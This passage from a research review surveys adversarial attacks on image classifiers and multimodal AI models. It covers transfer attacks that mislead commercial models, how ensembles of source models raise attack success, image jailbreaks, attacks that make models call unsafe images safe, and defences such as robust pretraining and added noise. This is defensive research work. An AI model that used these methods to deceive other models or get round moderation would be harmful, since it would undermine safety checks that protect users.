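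These results are compatible with the gains against visible alterations. If a model misreads fewer of the possible changes to an image, an alteration chosen without reference to the model is less likely to fool it. But an attacker who searches needs to find only one change that works, and many may still work against a large model. This is also consistent with the law of robustness, under which size is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

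Larger models may still benefit more from a defence. *Dithering Defense* tests a defence that redraws each image with only a few brightness levels before the model classifies it. Under the strongest attack not adapted to this step, the defence restored the score to 72.0% for the small model, 82.8% for the base model and 88.9% for the large one. These figures are upper bounds on the score against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

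### What more computation buys in adversarial training

Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most defences, so researchers have asked how far it improves with scale. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10. By then, the best published robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 had risen from 44% to 71% over about six years, often through very large training runs at industrial labs.

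They varied the number of parameters from 36 million to 266 million, along with the training method, the strength of the attacks used in training, and whether the model also saw a million synthetic images. For each level of training computation, they took the best result and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × (training computation)^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about five million times as much computation. That last figure is very rough because the exponent is rounded. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 30,000, and a smaller exponent would make it far larger. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation.

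The curve describes only the training recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, and other recipes could do better. Their best model reached 60.14%, well below the published 71%. They also rebuilt one published model with its listed settings and got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. They suspect that some leading methods depend on small details of the training setup. Models trained with the synthetic images also improved faster with more computation than models trained without them, which suggests that a shortage of data partly limited performance.

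Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined that supply directly. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and used seven versions of the image generator to vary the quality of the images. For perfect synthetic data, their formula for the training objective's loss on attacked test data, where lower is better, reduces to:

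loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither can reduce E. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation was to increase parameters and images at about the same rate.

The previous leading network had 267 million parameters and reached about 70.7% robust accuracy. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with 79 million parameters by training on more images. When computation is limited, a larger network can be less robust than a smaller one because it is trained on fewer images.

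Bartoldson and colleagues' best model learned from 500 million training samples. It classified 73.71% of altered images correctly, about three points above the previous leader, and 93.68% of unaltered ones. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. That is up to a billion times the computation used for their best model, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The estimate assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. They expect better ones to reduce the computation needed and consider them more promising than scale alone.

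### The plateau and the images people also misread

The fitted curves levelled off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Three members of the team and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 tried to classify them.

They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original object, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model.

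An image that people also misread is not an adversarial example, although the standard benchmark counts it as a model failure. People also misread more than a quarter of the images this model appeared to fail on, so those failures were not perceptual weaknesses. The tight limit on pixel changes had not kept these images readable.

If people correctly read all 7,371 images that the model read correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This is close to the plateau in the fitted curves, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid images explain the plateau. The agreement is suggestive but could be partly luck, because the human figure comes from three members of the research team reading images made to fool one particular model, and the curves extend far beyond the training runs they were fitted to.

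Invalid images don't explain why the model does worse than people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%, but the estimate for people also rose, to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. This gap doesn't compare people and the model under equally strong attacks, because the attacker designed the images to fool the model, not people.

### Current scores and the price of robustness

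*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The table shows the leading model for each of three datasets, including CIFAR-100, which consists of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack success rate is calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
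|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, although Bunzel's comparison appeared in July 2026. Later models that nobody has submitted could be more robust. The ranking shows slow progress on CIFAR-10, where the leader is about 1.6 points ahead of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model and uses the same network design, with a modification made after training. Success rates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are similar, but the ImageNet attacker has half the budget, so the rates don't show that the two problems are equally hard.

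Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Part of the gap between robust models and the best ordinary models comes from differences in design and training data, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR comparisons relied on a similar design because no score existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same design. With exact matches only, the difference was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

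The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered images has narrowed. In 2019, the robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024, their average had risen to 77.4%, and the gap was less than 14 points. Some of this improvement probably comes from better network designs, which also help ordinary models.

Adversarial training also takes more compute, because the developer has to attack the images at every step. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a step with the usual ten-round attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Developers who compete on ordinary accuracy and cost have good reason to leave adversarial training out. If they do, larger models will remain vulnerable to worst-case attacks even though a partial remedy exists.

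### Attack and defence spending in text models

Attackers can also use more computation, which none of these image experiments measured. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) varied the computation used for both attack and defence, but they studied only text models. Their results are not direct evidence about vision, though they show how the balance between attack and defence can change with model size.

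The experiments used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. The attacks added text to the input to make the model change a correct answer.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. More attack computation steadily raised the success rate against models of every size.

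Adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. In the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original computation, an attack with the same amount of computation succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process.

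Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than double its previous compute to maintain that success rate. Attackers therefore had the advantage whenever both sides increased compute at the same rate.

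Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, since attacking them took more resources for the same amount of defensive training. If that trend continued, defence would eventually require fewer resources than attack for large enough models. This extrapolates from models of up to about 12 billion parameters and assumes that the defender has trained against the kind of attack used.

When Howe and colleagues moved the added text from the end of the input to slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones lost more. When they moved it to the beginning, training against the original attack did not reliably protect models of any size.

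## Attacks on current multimodal models

A multimodal model takes images or sound as well as text, and usually answers in free text. Models that take images typically have two main parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses these numbers and the user's question to write an answer. Because the language model never receives the picture itself, it can reason sensibly and still give a wrong answer if the photograph shows a dog but the encoder's numbers correspond to a ship.

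Outsiders usually develop an altered image on one or more open models, called source models, and then check whether it transfers to a commercial one.

### Success rates on commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested 24 multimodal models, including ten they class as frontier commercial systems. They altered each of 1,000 photographs to make models describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. In one example, the models described an altered photograph of a butterfly as a person asleep in bed with cats. A language model then compared each tested model's description of the altered photograph with its description of the randomly chosen one and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

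With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across the ten frontier models. Rates ranged from 62.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for xAI's Grok, with GPT-5.4 at 77.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 81.6%. The researchers made the images without using any of these models. The average was 81.7% against the other 14 models, many of them small and open.

On six of the ten frontier models, average attack success fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The decline varied widely between models. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced success from 79.7% to 25% against Kimi K2.5, but only from 77.2% to 52% against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the most resistant of the six at the largest budget but only the third most resistant at the smallest. The figures for individual models at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages,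 which suggests a sample of about 100 images. Gaps of ten points between models could therefore be due to chance.

The altered images also reduced the six models' average accuracy on a set of specific questions with known answers about photographs, from 60.7% to 16.1%. This result supports the main figures because it doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion of how similar two descriptions are.

Nie and colleagues also tested content moderation by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are stronger than most of the models in the main test, whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In some cases, the models justified calling an unsafe image safe by describing something harmless, such as people walking near a wall.

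The researchers sent digital files straight to the models, so the rates don't apply to printed pictures or to scenes viewed through a camera. They used numerical measures and sample pictures to assess how visible the changes were, which is weaker evidence than a test with human viewers. The budget of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 that *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* criticised as easy to catch with simple detectors.

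Success rates also depended on the AI judge's threshold, falling as the researchers raised the passing mark and approaching zero against many models at the strictest marks. Many descriptions mixed the original and target pictures. When the attack tried to turn a motorboat into sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a vehicle, and Qwen 3.5 called the picture surreal and digitally manipulated, which would have given a user some warning.

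Some of the models tested from the large companies are cheaper versions, such as a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The large companies' models all predate the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 models, and Nie and colleagues warn against treating a result for one version as a measurement of another in the same family.

### How small models can fool large ones

A multimodal model can be very large and still have a small vision encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports that the encoder makes up between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the version with about 3 billion, but the encoder makes up 0.9% of the larger model and 18% of the smaller one. Nearly all the extra parameters are in the language model, so an image that misleads the shared encoder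 gives both language models the same misleading input.

Companies rarely say which encoders their commercial models use, but an attack can transfer between models with different encoders. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions may represent them in similar ways. Nie and colleagues compared how two open CLIP models and two open multimodal models internally arranged the same 1,000 captioned images, and found considerable overlap. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred far more often between small networks that arranged their features similarly. Similarity alone doesn't prove that an attack will transfer, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes their results less surprising.

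An attacker can also improve transfer by using more source models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 open image classifiers as sources and seven other classifiers as targets, with a budget of 8/255. The success rate followed a simple formula:

success rate = α × log(T) + C

T is the number of source models, C is the success rate with a single one, and α measures how quickly success rises. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Using more source models helps for a reason similar to why more training data helps a model. An image developed on one source model may exploit a quirk of that model alone. If it fools many source models, it probably exploits something they have in common, which an unfamiliar model is more likely to share.

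Adding source models also raised the success rate against defended targets, by more than 20 percentage points for adversarially trained classifiers and by more than 70 for one defence that tries to clean the image first. The source models had no special robustness.

Liu and colleagues then showed the images to three open multimodal models. Attacks built with few source models rarely succeeded against any of the three. As more source models were added, success rates rose at very different speeds, so a test with only one or two would have made the three look about equally robust. Phi-3-vision, which has fewer parameters than the other two, was the most resistant. With a group of CLIP encoders as sources, the researchers reached success rates above 90% against GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and above 80% against other commercial models.

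A logarithmic rise in success rate has to level off before it reaches 100%, and the more recent results show signs of this. The attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 60.0% of the time with one source model, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Anyone can download each new open vision model and use it as another source model, so an attacker's chances against a particular commercial model can improve even if that model never changes.

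Success against a known model does not reliably predict transfer to an unfamiliar one. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. The first phase used a model the teams knew, and the second added a hidden one. The team that led the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place rose to second. The second phase also had new scenes, and the scoring rewarded small changes as well as wrong answers, so transfer explains only part of the shift in rankings.

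Image jailbreaks, which are pictures meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, appear to transfer between models less easily. Nie and colleagues cite *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that attacks often lose much of their effect on unseen models. Lin, Paren and colleagues proposed a more transferable kind in 2026, so this limitation may not last.

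The difference probably arises because an attack can produce a false description just by changing what the encoder gives the language model, which then describes it as usual. A jailbreak also has to change how the language model behaves, and language models differ in their safety training. A 77% success rate for false descriptions therefore doesn't imply a similar rate for jailbreaks. The moderation results are closer to false descriptions, because the model still applied its rules, but to a scene that seemed harmless.

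### Whether newer models resist older attacks

Nie and colleagues also ran six earlier attacks on the same 24 models, all at 16/255.

| Attack and year of publication | Ten frontier models | Fourteen other models |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack, 2025 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| COA, 2025 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| M-Attack, 2025 | 36.2% | 49.1% |
| FOA-Attack, 2025 | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| M-Attack-V2, 2026 | 65.5% | 69.6% |
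| MPCAttack, 2026 | 64.6% | 71.5% |
| Nie and colleagues' attack, 2026 | 77.1% | 81.7% |

The models are the same in every row, so the improvement down the table comes entirely from the attacks. The frontier models' advantage also narrows, from 12.9 points under M-Attack to 4.6 under the newest attack.

The second group contains some recent models, so it is only a rough stand-in for older ones. Comparisons within a model family are more informative. M-Attack succeeded 57.8% of the time against Qwen3-VL, which has 8 billion parameters, and 40.9% against the later Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion. Under the newest attack, the gap shrank from 17 points to five (88.3% and 83.2%). In the Llama family, the gap grew instead. Llama 4 was more resistant than the smaller Llama 3.2 by 1.7 points under M-Attack and by 7.9 points under the newest attack.

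Even the strongest attack works better on some models than on others. It succeeded 95.5% of the time against the older LLaVA-v1.6, well above the frontier average. But the most resistant of the 24 models was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, against which it succeeded 49.2% of the time, and Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, resisted it better than seven of the ten frontier models. Design and training seem to matter at least as much as size.

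The title of the paper that introduced M-Attack reports a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, far above the rate Nie and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a similarly high rate for GPT-5. In both cases, differences in how each team set up the attack could account for much of the gap with Nie and colleagues' result.

A fixed set of images avoids that problem. The Attack-Bard collection contains 200 photographs that researchers altered in 2023 to fool Bard, then Google's chatbot. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) notes that these images fooled GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, 45% of the time, and tests them on a version of o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) reports that the attack success rate on o1 was 46% before the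 model used more reasoning. The tasks may not have been identical, but these figures show no sign that the newer model resisted the old images better.

These results fit persistent weaknesses better than a steady decline. Some newer models do resist some older attacks, but within about a year attackers have regained much of their earlier success rate. The best evidence against this reading is Seed 2.0 Lite. The six earlier attacks, which span several generations, each succeeded against it at most 23.4% of the time, although the newest attack reached 49.2%.

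### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues studied whether OpenAI's o1 models became more robust when they used more inference compute. On many text tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without adversarial training for those tasks. Exceptions included requests for harmful information where the safety rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find wording that did not clearly break the rules.

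Longer reasoning helped much less against image attacks. On the Attack-Bard photographs, the success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, according to McDonald and colleagues, a difference of about 14 images in a set of 200. Some of that drop may come from better image recognition in general, because Zaremba and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for the attack, and longer reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same photographs. The altered images were also made for a different model, so an attack designed for o1 would probably have succeeded more often.

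McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning helps against an attack only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. They compared three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, a small open multimodal model, with different amounts of adversarial training. In the table, the first number for each model is its average score under attack on two captioning and two question-answering tests, which is not a percentage because caption scores can exceed 100. The last two columns show accuracy on the Attack-Bard photographs, with 30 possible answers, before and after the model was asked to reason step by step.

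| Model | Adversarial training | Average score under attack | Unaltered photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, vision encoder only | 20.1 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive, encoder and full model | 61.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 12.5 points on unaltered photographs but only 6.5 on attacked ones. The two robust models gained about as much on attacked photographs as on unaltered ones. The old attack had no measurable effect on the most robust model, which scored 62.0% on both sets of photographs before reasoning.

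Much larger models without this training behaved like ordinary LLaVA. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision (90 billion parameters) by 5 points on unaltered photographs and half a point on attacked ones, and that of Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) by 10.5 and 5 points. Without reasoning, the attack cut Qwen's accuracy from 57.0% to 13.0%, so its size gave it little protection. These two models chose among 1,000 answers instead of 30, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

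The evidence from the photographs is weaker than it first appears. McDonald and colleagues count a gain only if it passes a strict statistical test. FARE-LLaVA's gain of 9.5 points passes and ordinary LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points fails, but the difference between them is only three points, or six photographs. Comparing each model's gains on attacked and unaltered images gives more persuasive evidence. Under attack, the three ordinary models lost roughly half or more of the benefit of reasoning, while the two robust models kept all of theirs.

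A second experiment gave the attacker full access to the three LLaVA versions. McDonald and colleagues used the extra inference compute to repeat an instruction that contradicted the attacker's aim, rather than for longer reasoning. They measured the average number of rounds the attack needed across 12 combinations of image and question. At a very large budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised this average from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust version, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary one.

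At this budget, some successful attacks on the robust version visibly changed the picture. For example, to make the model call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball's shape more cube-like. A person might have begun to see a cube too, and then the image would no longer be an adversarial example. Bartoldson and colleagues found images of this kind among the apparent failures of their best classifier.

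McDonald and colleagues also tested the 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of extra words of reasoning produced significant gains on attacked photographs only after the researchers made its vision encoder more robust. For one photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust version's reasoning included 28 mentions of the snout. The original version's reasoning included four mentions and the conclusion that the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

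Nie and colleagues tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at five levels of reasoning effort and found no reliable benefit from reasoning. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. In one case, the model resisted the attack when it answered directly but described the attacker's chosen scene after reasoning. The six-point rise would be well within chance on a sample of 100 images, so it is better evidence that reasoning failed to help than that it did harm.

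The three studies are compatible if reasoning can use only the information that the encoder passes on. The Attack-Bard images were old and made for another model, so they probably left o1 some evidence of the real object, and longer reasoning could use it a little. A robust encoder preserves more of that evidence, which would explain the larger gains in McDonald and colleagues' experiments. A strong modern attack may replace most of the evidence with a coherent false scene, and careful reasoning can then lead the model to describe that scene in more detail.

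The studies also measured attack success differently. Zaremba and colleagues counted every wrong label, while Nie and colleagues counted only descriptions close to the attacker's chosen picture. If reasoning turned a vague wrong answer into a precise one, the success rate would rise by Nie and colleagues' measure but stay the same by Zaremba and colleagues'.

Text experiments support the idea that reasoning helps most when a model can read its input correctly and check it against a clear rule. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models that handle only text. One model, whose prompt explicitly told it to ignore unwanted instructions hidden in documents, ignored about 35% of them when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, or word pieces, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. Longer reasoning made little difference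 to how often models refused harmful requests. It also created a new risk if attackers could read the reasoning, because longer reasoning was more likely to contain the forbidden material.

### Robust pretraining and random noise

Since reasoning depends on the encoder, a more direct defence is to make the encoder robust. Earlier methods adversarially fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP encoder while keeping it close enough to the original to fit into an existing multimodal model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA to work with encoders that had been adversarially trained from the start on a very large collection of images and captions.

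The table shows average scores on unaltered images and under the strongest white-box attack tested, with a budget of 8/255. The caption scores are again not percentages.

| Vision encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP adjusted afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
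| Robust pretraining | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust pretraining, then adversarial training with the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Robust pretraining did better than later adjustment on every reported measure. Compared with ordinary CLIP, it lowered caption scores on unaltered images by about four points and question-answering accuracy by less than three percentage points. Under attack, the model still lost half of its question-answering accuracy. Further adversarial training reduced that loss to about 39%, but also lowered scores on unaltered images.

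The order of training mattered. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a multimodal model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under the strongest attack were zero. The language model could not learn to compensate for an encoder whose output the attacker controlled.

A larger encoder with robust pretraining did slightly better. Its caption score was 100.0 on unaltered images, almost the same as ordinary CLIP's, and 44.2 under attack. The extra size nearly eliminated the drop in caption score that robust training causes on unaltered images, but it raised the score under attack by less than three points. This is consistent with the classifier experiments, where adversarial training improved slowly with scale.

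The robust models also resisted attempts to force a particular caption, which almost always succeeded against ordinary CLIP. They produced less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks too, although they had not been trained on jailbreaks.

Another defence, which needs less computation, adds random noise to each image before the model processes it. The noise barely changes how the model interprets an ordinary photograph, but it can disrupt an attack that depends on precise pixel values. Malik and colleagues measured the similarity between the encoder's outputs for attacked and original images, where 1 is a perfect match. Noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 for ordinary CLIP. For their most robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise hardly changed it.

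With ordinary CLIP, noise raised the scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and lowered scores on unaltered images only slightly. Noise still helped against an attacker who knew about it and prepared for it, but the benefit did not extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapted to the whole system. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only as a practical black-box defence. The scores it achieved are best treated as upper bounds, because adaptive attacks have often broken earlier defences. Warning the model in its instructions that an image might be altered helped only marginally with an ordinary encoder.

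The evidence for both defences comes mainly from small open models. Malik and colleagues worked mostly with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, and McDonald and colleagues left the adversarial training of frontier models to future work. They recommend adversarial training mainly for security applications, because it can reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

Black-box tests can put an upper limit on how well a commercial model's protections work, but they cannot reveal whether those protections already include robust pretraining or random noise. Fewer than a quarter of Nie and colleagues' attacks at 16/255 failed against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whatever protections those models had at the time.

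## Ordinary visual errors: models compared with people

Multimodal models also misread unaltered pictures. These errors show whether better models see ordinary scenes more as people do. An outsider who knows where a model regularly goes wrong may also be able to exploit its errors without altering an image.

### Counting and tracing

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built ActiveVision, a test of 85 questions that require a person to look around a picture several times. There are five questions for each of 17 tasks. One task is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. Another is to follow a rope from a marked end through its crossings and list the labelled points along the way. A program draws the shapes, so the researchers know the exact answer, and an image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph.

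Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Those scores come from only nine and three correct answers, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance. The human score suggests that the image generator rarely spoiled a question.

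The models counted too few items, and the shortfall grew as scenes became more crowded. On tracing tasks, they usually lost the path within the first step or two. On three tasks that required an ordered list of points or regions along a path, no model produced a completely correct list in any of 18 runs. On two tasks that required naming the changed parts of a picture, the models mostly answered that nothing had changed. GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at three of its five reasoning settings.

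Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. The pictures gave it no measurable help at the lowest reasoning setting, where it scored 2.4% with or without them.

Letting the models write and run their own image-processing code helped more. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% and GPT-5.5 reached 37.6%, though they took 12 to 14 minutes per question. The code often failed on realistic textures, and the models did not detect these failures. In one hedge maze, Claude's code classified a shadowed hedge as an open path, and Claude accepted the resulting impossible route.

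ActiveVision is a strict test that gives no credit for a count of 11 instead of 12. The six models also predate GPT-6, so the scores do not show how well the newest models count and trace.

### Judging what a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on what people infer at a glance, using 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. Examples include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and 6.6% without them.

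Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Perceptual errors, such as misjudging size or the direction someone is facing, made up 53%. Another 41% were failed inferences about things the picture did not show, and 5% were faulty logic. The perceptual share is surprisingly high, given that reviewers had removed questions that depended only on seeing fine detail. It could also be an underestimate, because Guo and colleagues counted missing a decisive visual cue, which accounted for 21% of errors, as a failed inference. Counting those errors as perceptual would raise the share to 74%.

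Different models also tended to fail for the same reason. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since asking whether a car will fit is likely to produce errors about size. Two models that both misjudge size can also give different wrong answers. Still, the result suggests that asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems.

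All the models faced the same questions, so their scores can show whether newer versions make fewer errors. The table follows three model families.

| Model family | Score of each successive version |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| GPT Sol 5.6, 6, 6.1 | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |

Each score has a margin of error of three to four points, so some of the gains between consecutive versions may not be real. But each series clearly improved overall, and Claude Opus nearly doubled its score in three versions. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

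Letting models crop and re-examine the pictures also raised the scores of four model set-ups by 5 to 20 points on a subset of 388 questions. It reduced most kinds of perceptual error, but mistakes about depth only fell from 102 to 101. A closer crop of a flat picture does not show how far apart two objects are.

### Where models match or beat people

The gap between models and people has closed on some visual tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 existing benchmarks and compared its scores with the human scores that the benchmarks' creators had reported.

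| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1% | 96.5% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Recognition | 77.0% | 98.9% |

The choice of benchmarks favoured those on which current models could still improve, so the table probably understates how well GPT-6 Astra does on everyday pictures.

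In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models did better than people at predicting the result of a movement in photographs, but not in simulated rooms. They showed a picture, described how an object in it would move, and asked about the result, such as whether the object would end up closer to the camera than another. On photographs of real tabletops, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.9% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 88.9%, compared with 77.2% for people. On simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra 60.2%.

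The human figure for the simulated rooms rests on only 120 answers and has a standard error of about four points, so the comparison there is close to a tie. The lead on real photographs is probably too large to be due to chance alone. However, Liu and colleagues derived the correct answers for those photographs from software estimates of the objects' positions. They left out close calls and checked the questions by hand, but any remaining errors in the answer key would count against people who judged the scene correctly.

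Models may also be better than people at noticing some visual details. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports one example, based on tests of 19 models.

Models can improve greatly on older tests whose questions stay the same. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues collected pairs of photographs that look clearly different to people but that CLIP represented as nearly the same. People scored 95.7% on questions about the pairs, and GPT-4V scored 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues now list this test, called MMVP, among several that models have largely mastered.

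### How the choice of questions affects the score

Suppose a model answers 98% of 10,000 easy questions correctly. A researcher who builds a test from the 200 it got wrong will report a score of 0%. The test proves that the errors exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Many benchmarks use a milder form of this selection. *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (University of Sydney, 2026) describes how the creators of this test of expert knowledge rejected any question that a leading model could answer. The test was thus designed to produce low scores, and OpenAI's o1 then scored only 8%.

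*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to 2,876 everyday visual questions, removing those that current models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 65.6%, although a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was correct. It scored only 27.5% on counting, compared with 82.7% on counting in the benchmarks that Rasheed and colleagues used. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the filter probably explains a good part of the gap.

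The way questions are selected can also raise the human score. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, which guaranteed a perfect human score. A new group of people would probably miss some. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions, partly by requiring reviewers to agree, but they then measured how well people answered.

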